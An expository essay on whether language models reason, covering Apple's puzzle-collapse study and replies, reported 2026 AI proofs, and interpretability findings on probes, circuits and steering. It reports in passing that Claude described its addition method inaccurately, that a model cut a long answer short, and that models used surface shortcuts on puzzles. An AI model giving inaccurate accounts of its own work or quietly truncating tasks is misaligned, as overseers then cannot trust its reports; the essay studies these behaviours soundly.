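Claude also did surprisingly badly at River Crossing. It almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but in River Crossing with three actors and three agents it got only about four moves into an 11-move solution. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few of them in training. A system that matches familiar cases would be expected to do worse on such puzzles. However, River Crossing also requires a different kind of work, because the solver has to try out combinations of passengers and look ahead, while someone who knows the rule for the Tower of Hanoi can simply follow it.

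### Output limits and impossible crossings

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days. Alex Lawsen credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. The paper's clearest point is that the River Crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had counted every attempt at those cases as a failure. They later removed the cases, but replied that their conclusion still stands because the models were already failing with three pairs, which is solvable.

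Lawsen also argues that the models ran out of tokens for their answers. At about ten tokens per move, listing the moves for twelve disks takes some 41,000 tokens, and listing them for thirteen takes 82,000, which exceeds the limit. But the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, where the list takes fewer than 3,000 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the limit can't explain these earlier failures and suggests that the models stopped early without being cut off. When someone else repeated the experiment, one model stopped partway with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

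A habit of cutting long answers short could well explain why the token counts fell, but not why the models made wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255. A model that had just stopped there would have left a correct but unfinished list.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for fifteen disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials to give a precise success rate. Lawsen takes this as evidence that the models understand the algorithm and were failing to write out the long list of moves. But it is weak evidence against approximate retrieval, because textbooks use the Tower of Hanoi to teach programming, so the training text must contain this program many times.

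The two experiments are compatible because the models could state the method but couldn't carry it out for long without running a program. Shojaee and colleagues compare the request for a program to a student's complaint that software could do the integrals in her exam. The teacher already has the answers and wants to know what the student can do. The comparison is partly fair, but a student who wrote the software herself would have shown some understanding, and few people would think that proving it also required writing out 32,767 moves.

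Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose group published results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should "be able to apply an algorithm reliably", whatever one calls it. The models of early 2025 failed by that standard. The way they failed also matters for whether they reason. A solver who misplaces a disk at move 600 has a general method but lost concentration, while one who does worse on the opening moves because the puzzle is larger may not have the method at all.

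### Testing newer models

Bubeck claims that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have this problem. If he is right, the collapse is a limitation of certain models rather than of language models in general. He also said it would be interesting to revisit Apple's results.

The puzzles are easy to run again, because a simulator can check a solution of any length, but the results would be harder to interpret than in 2025. Apple's paper made these four puzzles famous, so newer training text probably includes discussions of them and their solutions. They also suit training on checked answers, because a program can generate endless new examples. A model that now moves twelve disks without a mistake may follow procedures reliably in general, or it may have trained heavily on that puzzle.

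A better test would be a puzzle with unfamiliar rules and a method for solving it written out in the prompt. A model that can follow procedures in general should solve it the first time and keep solving it as the puzzle grows, while one that has only practised the Tower of Hanoi should fail sooner. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that most of the time the models "probably are not learning the algorithm", and he attributes their progress to more examples and well-designed rewards.

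### Shortcuts and fragile successes

High scores can also mislead. Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute tested reasoning models on visual puzzles that resemble analogies. According to Quanta Magazine, the models did extremely well, but by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'".

A puzzle might show three pairs of coloured grids, where the second grid in each pair keeps one shape from the first and leaves out the rest. The intended rule is "keep the largest shape", but if the largest shape is red in all three examples, the shortcut "keep the red shape" works too. If the largest shape in the test grid is also red, both rules give the right answer, so the score doesn't show which one the model used. A test grid whose largest shape is blue would distinguish the two rules, because only the intended one would give the right answer.

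The shortcut in this example is a general rule that would work the same way on any number of grids, but it is the wrong rule. A person could make the same mistake, since three examples never determine a single rule. But it does count against a model if it consistently picks rules that people would find superficial.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) collects several hundred studies of mistakes and sorts the mistakes into three types. Fundamental failures come from a model's architecture or training and affect many kinds of task. Limitations affect one area, such as social judgement. In a robustness failure, the model seems to do well until someone changes the question slightly.

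Many of their examples are robustness failures. In some, a model's answer changes when the question is reworded, which violates Højer's first condition, or when irrelevant information is added. In others, a text changes a piece of information several times, and the earlier versions interfere with a model's recall of the latest one far more than with a person's.

Tests of whether a model can track what other people believe show how such results change over time. In one standard test, a container has the wrong label, and the model must predict what someone who hasn't opened it will expect to find inside. GPT-3 mostly failed tests like this, and GPT-4 struggled with some. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, solved many of the standard versions, but small changes still led it to wrong answers. We would expect this if the model had learned the well-known examples better than the idea behind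 them.

Song and colleagues say they don't aim to settle whether models reason as people do, and their survey couldn't settle it. They count any answer that departs far enough from logic, relevance or fact as a reasoning failure, so a wrong date could qualify. Such research also tends to begin when someone notices a striking mistake, so it is good for finding weaknesses but not for estimating how often they occur. Many of the studies tested models that are now well out of date.

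### Points one unit apart

In 2026, models produced previously unknown solutions to mathematical problems. This is a different kind of evidence from Apple's puzzles, where models failed to produce solutions that were already known.

In 1946, Paul Erdős posed the unit distance problem, asking how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with neighbouring points one unit apart, each point away from the edge has four others at that distance, which gives about 2n pairs. If neighbouring points are a fifth of a unit apart, each point away from the edge has twelve others exactly one unit away, which gives about 6n pairs. Four of the twelve are five steps along a row or column, and the other eight are three steps in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Still finer grids can give more pairs, because more combinations of steps span exactly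 one unit.

Erdős used such grids to reach n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that this would be true of any arrangement. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many n, the model constructed arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

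The proof starts from Erdős's grid. Mathematicians can describe the points of a square grid as numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, and coincidences like 3² + 4² = 5² come from the way these numbers factorise. The model replaced these numbers with more complicated number systems that contain many more such coincidences. It then used results from algebraic number theory to prove that suitable systems exist. Number theorists knew those results well but were surprised that they applied to distances in a plane.

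Of the year's major results, this is the clearest case of a model working alone. OpenAI says the model was a general-purpose reasoning model that wasn't trained specifically for mathematics and had no additional software to search through proof strategies. The company tested it on a collection of Erdős's problems. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that the paper lists OpenAI as its only author, but that Lijie Chen ran the model and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof. Mathematicians outside the company then checked it too and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

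### A method too large to run

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. Each 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find out whether any choice of true and false for the variables meets them all. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices, so thirty variables give about a billion. Faster methods than trying every choice have long existed, but Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that the hypothesis was that the time needed in the worst case still grows exponentially.

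On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the hypothesis, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later. Both companies published algorithms whose running time is 2 to the power of something that grows more slowly than n. Anthropic's also counts the choices that meet the conditions, which is harder than finding whether any exist. Anthropic reports that an internal research version of Claude discovered the result, which has a formal proof in Lean. The website hosting the paper labels it as mostly AI-generated text, of which people understand "some parts".

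These algorithms have no practical use so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm does nothing cleverer than trying every choice until the input has 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so the algorithm is an exhaustive search on any input that would fit in a computer's memory.

This makes the result unusually informative about how the model could have found it. In a puzzle or a programming task, a model can try things and keep whatever works. But nobody can run this algorithm on an input where it is faster, so trial runs could not have shown that it works, and the only way to establish that was to prove it.

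### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all the relevant zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Two results on the hypothesis, from August and November, came from a larger setup than a model answering a question.

In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had proved that at least 67.2% of these zeros are on the line, up from the previous best of 41.6%. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who isn't a mathematician, had asked it to attempt the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked, and Sumner told it to keep going. It then spent a day and a half coordinating about sixty more copies of Claude, which ran thousands of numerical checks, wrote hundreds of programs and reviewed one another's proofs. They also searched 54 papers to check that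 nobody had already found the result. The proof combines two lines of recent research with a paper from 2000.

In October, an AI produced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement than the Riemann hypothesis. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts worked through the proof in detail, which they hadn't done for other recent AI proofs.

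On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the full hypothesis. Alpöge began with an approach that worked in a simpler setting and steered the search towards a similar situation in the real problem. Claude supplied much of the later argument, in areas of mathematics where Alpöge is not an expert.

Alpöge released the proof in Lean. It is about 17 million lines long, according to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Rubinstein ran four checks on it, including one with an independently written checker, and found no errors. Five days after the announcement, others at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed. People are still trying to understand the proof. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of several AI systems, but it relies on thirteen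 statements that it doesn't prove itself.

The length of the proof raises the same problem as the Tower of Hanoi. If a system had a one-in-a-million chance of getting each line wrong, its chance of writing 17 million correct lines would be about one in 24 million. Lean makes such a proof feasible by rejecting faulty lines so that the system can try again. A model that can't list 255 moves without a mistake and one that helps to write 17 million correct lines may therefore differ less in their reliability per step than in whether anything catches their errors. Kambhampati and Mitchell both told Quanta Magazine that current systems succeed partly because ordinary software often guides and checks their output.

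Outside checking can't explain the unit distance proof if, as Bubeck said, the model didn't use the proof checker Lean or any other outside help. In that case, the model had to avoid mistakes or find them itself.

### What a proof shows that a test score doesn't

A benchmark's answer key, or something like it, may be in the training text, while an open problem has no answer key. Many benchmarks also check only the final answer, which a model can reach by luck or through two errors that cancel out. Checking a proof requires checking the argument itself, and a single gap can invalidate it.

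A proof is one success and doesn't show how often the system fails. OpenAI tried its model on a collection of problems, and Claude produced 650 bad ideas about the zeta function before a good one. A benchmark of a thousand questions gives a failure rate, which someone needs to know before relying on a model.

The published successes might also come only from problems that happened to suit the models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, thinks this was a reasonable suspicion until November. He argues that the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it in advance as the result to watch for (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The number of results also counts against this suspicion. OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most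 famous problem*).

### Whether retrieval could produce a proof

Retrieval could have supplied at most the parts of these proofs. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the tools in the unit distance proof aren't new, although using them on this problem appears to be. In the article, Bubeck said that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman thought AI has an advantage because it can pursue difficult approaches for longer than people can without getting overwhelmed.

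Kambhampati's account can explain where the parts came from. A model trained on most of mathematics may well produce a theorem about number systems when a problem about grids resembles something in that field. Retrieval by resemblance might even work very well here, because the training data includes more mathematics than any mathematician has read.

The idea that models match familiar cases has more trouble explaining how the parts of an argument fit together. A theorem applies only when its conditions are met exactly. The similarity network from the argument about the lamp would output "locked" for a turquoise lamp because turquoise is close to blue, but in a proof, treating a near match as a match is an error. To use theorems from number theory on unit distances, the model had to show that its construction met their conditions, and it couldn't have copied this step because the construction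 was new. A long, correct and new argument is therefore good evidence that many of its steps depended on exactly what the conditions were.

A defender of retrieval could reply that a system with a checker doesn't need careful steps, because it can propose whatever looks similar to a familiar case and let Lean reject the failures. This objection has some force for the Riemann proof, but less for the unit distance proof, where nothing outside the model was checking the work. Even with Lean, the proposals have to be right fairly often, because a program that guessed at random would never finish the proof, even with Lean catching its errors.

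So it is hard to maintain that the best models of 2026 only match familiar cases, at least in mathematics. It is less clear whether their methods extend to other subjects. Williams suggests that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not carry over far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and programming, so models could solve the hardest problems there and still struggle to plan a wedding. If so, their methods would work on new problems but not on new subject matter, and the models would fall short of what Shea calls content-general computation.

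Researchers could test this because the two kinds of problem sometimes have the same structure. Seating wedding guests at two tables, when certain groups of three mustn't all sit together, is a version of 3-SAT in which each guest is a variable and the two tables stand for true and false. If a model solved the problem when it was stated with variables but failed when it was stated with guests, its method would depend on the wording. If it solved both versions, or failed equally often on both, the subject matter would not be limiting its performance.

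## What has been found inside the network

If a model solved both the 3-SAT problem about variables and the one about wedding guests, it might be using one method for both or a separate method for each, and its answers wouldn't show which. Researchers can investigate this more closely in a language model than in a person, because they can read every number in the network and change any of them during a calculation. But it is hard to work out what the numbers stand for.

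### Reading the numbers and changing them

Researchers usually use a probe to read the vectors inside a network. Millière and Buckner give the example of testing whether a model keeps track of the plural subject in "The keys to the cabinet". Researchers run the model on many sentences, record the vector at one layer for each, and train a probe to tell singular subjects from plural ones using those vectors. If the probe also works on new sentences, the vectors contain information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

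Even if a probe can read information from a model's activations, the model may not use that information. It could be a by-product of other computation. A powerful probe might even compute the answer itself. Given vectors that store only 27 and 14, it could learn to multiply them and output 378.

To test whether the model uses the information about singular and plural, researchers remove it from the vector, leave everything else unchanged, and let the model continue. If it now writes "The keys to the cabinet is", it was relying on that information. They can also study mistakes by checking whether the probe outputs "singular" when the model wrongly writes "is", and whether correcting the vector also corrects the verb.

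Interventions can mislead too. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess, points out that the conclusion can depend on what researchers choose to corrupt, what they replace it with and what they measure, even for the same model and data. Setting a vector to zero, for example, may put the network into a state it never normally enters, and almost anything could go wrong after that. A common precaution is to copy in values from the same network's run on a slightly different input.

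### A network that learned to trace variables

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, used this kind of swap on a network they had trained from scratch to read simple programs. Their programs had 17 lines, but a shorter one would look like this:

```
k = 2
c = 5
j = k
b = j
w = j
#w:
```

The last line is a query for the value of w. To find it, you follow w to j, j to k, and k to 2, ignoring b and c. The chains had up to four steps. The network had 12 layers and 37.8 million weights and trained on 450,000 programs.

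At first the model learned only that the answer is a digit, and got about 12% right. Its accuracy then rose to 56%, mostly by giving the number on the first or second line. This shortcut often worked because the longer chains tended to start near the top of the program. Much later in training, accuracy jumped again and eventually passed 99.9%, regardless of where the answer was or how many steps led to it.

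To see how the finished network did this, Wu and colleagues ran it on pairs of programs that differed in one digit, such as k = 2 and k = 7. They copied the vector at one position and layer from the second run into the first. If the network then answered 7, that vector carried the value. The positions and layers where this worked showed how the value moved through the network. It started on its own line, moved at around layer 7 to the line that referred to it, moved at around layer 8 to the next line, and reached the question in the last few layers. One attention head, a unit that moves information between positions, took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network reused an operation rather than learning a new one for each step.

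They also found that the network stored names and numbers in separate parts of its vectors. Swapping only the part for numbers had the expected effect in 92% of cases, and swapping only the part for names had the expected effect in 87%.

This computation is content-general, since it works the same way for any of the 26 letters and ten digits. But the network also kept using its first shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, it still mostly fetched it directly, without following the chain. In programs with four steps, the trail disappeared after the second step, although the network's answers were correct. A network that uses about one layer per step couldn't follow a chain of fifty steps this way in a single pass, just as it couldn't follow a long list of cup swaps.

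Much larger models may work similarly. Wu and colleagues cite a study that traced the retrieval of variables in arithmetic problems to nine attention heads and one other component in LLaMA-13B, which has 13 billion weights.

### Othello and the objection from local rules

Accurate answers can also come from a large collection of rules that each cover one small situation. Critics suspect that networks usually work this way, and both they and their opponents cite Othello-GPT, a transformer with 25 million weights trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, then flips them to her own colour. One move can change many squares, so it is hard to tell from a list of moves what the board looks like. Yet more than 99% of the moves Othello-GPT predicts are legal.

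*Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that probes could read the state of an Othello board from the network's vectors. The researchers then changed the vectors until the probe's output showed one altered square, and found that the network now predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) describes a simpler intervention, which adds a vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at each layer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen, on the game and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

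The critics' evidence concerns how the network works out the board. In 2024, researchers analysing an eight-layer version found a neuron that follows a rule about a few specific squares. If someone has just played on A4, and there are discs on B4 and C4, the neuron pushes the network towards counting B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. It does nothing for the same arrangement one row down. It is also sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it. Other neurons recognised about three quarters of the 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. The researchers' best guess was that the network uses a great many such rules and has no compact method, though they couldn't exclude the possibility that it has one.

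Both findings can be true. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating its picture of the board and then using that picture to predict legal moves. The network can do this even if it builds the picture from content-specific steps, where what it learned about row 4 doesn't help with row 5.

The transformer's design may explain why the network uses many small rules. A person updates the board after every move, but the network can't carry a finished board from one move to the next, for the same reason that it can't follow a long list of cup swaps without writing out the steps. It has to work out every board almost from scratch within eight layers, and many small rules applied at once suit that task better than one rule applied twenty times in a row.

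Networks that play games can also do more than apply rules about the current position. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program built on a transformer, represents the best moves for later turns, and that in some positions its choice of move depends heavily on these representations. Leela isn't a language model, but the result counts against the general claim that trained networks contain only simple heuristics.

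### Planning before the first written step

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied planning in a model that writes out its steps. They trained the smallest version of GPT-2, with about 100 million weights, from scratch on school math problems generated by a program. Each problem describes how quantities, such as the number of backpacks in each film studio, depend on one another. The sentences come in random order, and many of the quantities are irrelevant to the question. The example solutions compute only the quantities needed for the answer.

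The model trained on problems that took at most 21 operations, but it got about 84% right on problems that took 32. It can't have been filling in memorised solutions, because the training data excluded the outlines of the test solutions. There were also at least 90 trillion possible outlines, far too many for such a small network to store.

The model hardly ever computed anything unnecessary. Suppose X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and the problem is to find Y. The model would compute X and then Y, and leave out E. Once it has X, it could compute either E or Y next, so it must have some way of telling which is needed.

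Ye and colleagues looked for this in the model's vectors after it had read the problem but before it had written anything. On problems as long as those in training, their probes predicted with over 99% accuracy whether the solution would need a given quantity. The probes also detected which quantities depended on which others, even before the question appeared and even for quantities that no solution needed. None of the training solutions spelled this out. Working out the dependencies early may still have been useful, because it prepares the model for whatever question comes next.

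The probes also helped to explain mistakes. When the model mistakenly computed a quantity too early, the probe for "needed and ready to compute" was wrong about that quantity in roughly 40–60% of cases, compared with 1–2% overall. Many of the errors therefore seem to come from a faulty plan rather than from chance in picking the next token.

Nobody in this study changed the plan to see whether the written solution would follow it, so the evidence shows that the model contained the information but not that it used it. Probes on an untrained network did much worse, so the original probes weren't simply solving the problems themselves. The link with mistakes also suggests that the model used the information, although a confusing problem might cause errors in the probe and the model separately.

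Depth mattered more than size. On the problems with 32 operations, a network with four wide layers got 27% right, while one with 20 narrow layers and about half as many weights got 87%. At lower layers, the probes could detect that a quantity was needed if it was close to the question. If it was further away, they could detect this only at higher layers. We would expect this if the network worked backwards from the question, layer by layer. The method works for all the names and quantities in these problems, but the network was trained only on this kind of text.

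### A syllogism circuit that knowledge can disturb

GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million weights, learned from ordinary web text, so the same network has to handle both logic and facts about the world. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) gave it unfinished arguments like "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". They counted an answer as correct if the model gave C a higher probability than B, because answering B would only repeat the first premise.

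They compared the model's runs on these arguments with runs in which they had broken the link between the premises, by changing the second B to another letter. Swapping vectors between the two let them trace a circuit, a set of parts that together perform the task. It works in four stages:

1. Early layers favour B, because B came after "All A are" the first time.
2. Several attention heads detect that B occurs twice.
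3. Another head lowers the score of the repeated term.
4. Later heads carry information about the terms to the last position, where C now comes out ahead of B.

Performance fell when Kim and colleagues disabled the heads in this circuit, and the circuit was enough to restore it when they disabled all the other heads. The circuit also worked with numbers in place of letters, and with "Each A is B" in place of "All A are B". This is good evidence that the computation generalizes across content, but the method is strange. The network starts with a bad guess and corrects it by crossing out a repeated term, whereas a logician would apply a rule. Kim and colleagues tested only valid forms of argument, so they didn't find out whether the circuit would also cross out "water" in the argument about flowers and roses and reach the invalid conclusion.

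The circuit was still necessary when words replaced the letters. On its own, it recovered much of the model's performance when the premises were true, as in "All men are humans. All humans are mortal", but not when they were false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond".

The researchers also replaced the subject of the argument (pilots, for example). This should not affect whether "blond" or "people" correctly completes the sentence. The change had almost no effect when the arguments used letters, but a large average effect when they used words, so knowledge about the subject was interfering with the logic.

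The circuit explains a limited ability. GPT-2 Medium completed only 67% of arguments of this form correctly, and it got above 60% on just four of the 15 valid forms in the test. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for those four. The researchers found similar suppression of the repeated term in several newer models, which were often more accurate. These are the percentages they got right:

| Model | Letters | True premises | False premises |
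|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 99 | 40 | 51 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100 | 81 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 99 | 90 |

The two larger models did worse when the premises were false, as people often do. But Pythia did badly with words even when the premises were true, so belief can't be the only source of interference.

### From Dallas through Texas to Austin

Commercial models are harder to study, partly because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model, by training a more readable network to imitate part of it. This network contains 30 million features, units that often respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they could then draw a graph of which features activate which others. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*,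 explains the method. Because the graph describes the imitation, they tested it by changing the corresponding activity in Claude itself.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". This is evidence that Claude used the state, rather than only a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. The graph also contained a more direct shortcut, so the model seemed to use both routes.

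When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it named something that wasn't a capital. They then replaced the features for Texas with the features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, but Claude answered "Sacramento", the capital of California, which it wouldn't have done if it had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

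Each step is specific to its content, because knowing the capital of Texas doesn't help find the capital of California. The way the steps combine is more general, since the second step works with whichever state the first one supplies. This generality has limits, as some replacements that weren't American states had to be applied more strongly to change the answer.

The same researchers found that Claude sometimes plans several words ahead. Asked to continue a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it had written any of the second line, and changing those features at that point affected how the line ended. The researchers found such features in only about half the poems they examined, but those cases show that a system that outputs one token at a time can prepare for later ones.

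### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude adds numbers by combining two partial calculations. For 36 + 59, one group of features adds a number near 36 to a number near 60 and produces an estimate of about 92. Another group computes the last digit of the sum from the last digits of the two numbers, 6 and 9, which gives 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens. That is the method taught in schools, but the graph shows a different one. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums from explanations in its training data, and learned to do them by a separate process. The shoppers who explained their choice of stockings also gave a sensible account that didn't match what had happened.

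Claude, like most people, has memorised that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. This is a small rule like the ones in Othello-GPT, but Claude uses it in very different contexts. The feature for this rule was active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict when a measurement would end, and in a list of references that included volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To predict the year of that volume, the model in effect added 36 to 1959 and got 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

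The rule about A4 works only in one corner of the Othello board, while the rule about 6 and 9 works wherever the text requires a sum. A collection of local rules can therefore support a fairly general ability if another part of the network determines when to apply them. Researchers do not yet know how Claude detects that a list of references requires addition.

These examples are selected successes. The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. It also doesn't explain how the attention patterns form, so it can't show why the network drew on one word and not another.

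### Reasoning models as they write

Most of these circuits operate within a single forward pass, but a reasoning model may make thousands of passes before it answers. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (*Therefore I am. I Think*, 2026) asked whether such a model has already decided when it starts to write. They studied Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which have roughly 4 and 9 billion weights, using requests that required the model to decide whether to use a software tool.

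Before either model had written a single intermediate token, a probe could predict the decision with a score above 90%, on a scale where guessing gets 50%. To test whether this early state mattered, the researchers averaged the vectors from cases where the model went on to use a tool, and subtracted the average from cases where it didn't. They then added the difference, v, to the model's own vectors, h, with a strength α:

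h′ = h + αv

Adding or subtracting this vector at the strongest settings reversed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction. A vector from an unrelated task reversed none.

The written steps often supported the changed behavior. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available set the volume. Qwen normally wrote that it couldn't play music. With the vector added, it wrote that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100", and did so.

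This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, but it doesn't show that the early state settles the decision. Esakkiraja and colleagues kept adding the vector while the model wrote, so it could also have influenced every later step. Choosing a tool is also a task where Datta and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's written steps rarely matter.

Boppana and colleagues trained probes on DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller relatives. Their results suggest that how early a probe can predict a model's final answer depends on how hard the task is for that model. On the same set of mostly factual questions, the probes could predict R1's final answer early in its text, but for a distilled model with 1.5 billion weights they started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. In one question about the programming language Python, the probe on R1 first predicted the answer that was right for an older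 version, then switched at about the point where R1 wrote that the newer version works differently.

The timing was not always so neat. In some tests, the probe's reading tended to change before the model reconsidered in writing, and in others it tended to change afterward. Boppana and colleagues only read the vectors, so their results don't establish which change caused the other.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a vector, taken from a base model, that makes a reasoning model backtrack when researchers add it to the model's activations. Adding the same vector to the base model does not make it backtrack. So the base model already represented something relevant, perhaps a more abstract idea than backtracking, and further training taught the network to act on it. This fits the finding by Venhoff and colleagues that reinforcement learning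 mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has.

Some of what the written steps contribute also seems to carry over from one problem to another. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) tested ordinary language models with and without written steps. Copying vectors from a run with steps into a run without them made the second run more like the first. Vectors from a different question had a similar but weaker effect, which suggests that the steps supply more than facts about the problem at hand. But models differ in how much they use the steps. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) changed the activity in several models layer by layer and found that some wrote plausible steps but relied on them very little.

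None of these studies traces a reasoning model's method all the way from question to answer. Wu and colleagues nearly did this for their small network, but a solution of tens of thousands of tokens is much harder to trace than a 17-line program. Boppana and colleagues point out that existing tools mostly examine single tokens or layers and work poorly on very long texts.
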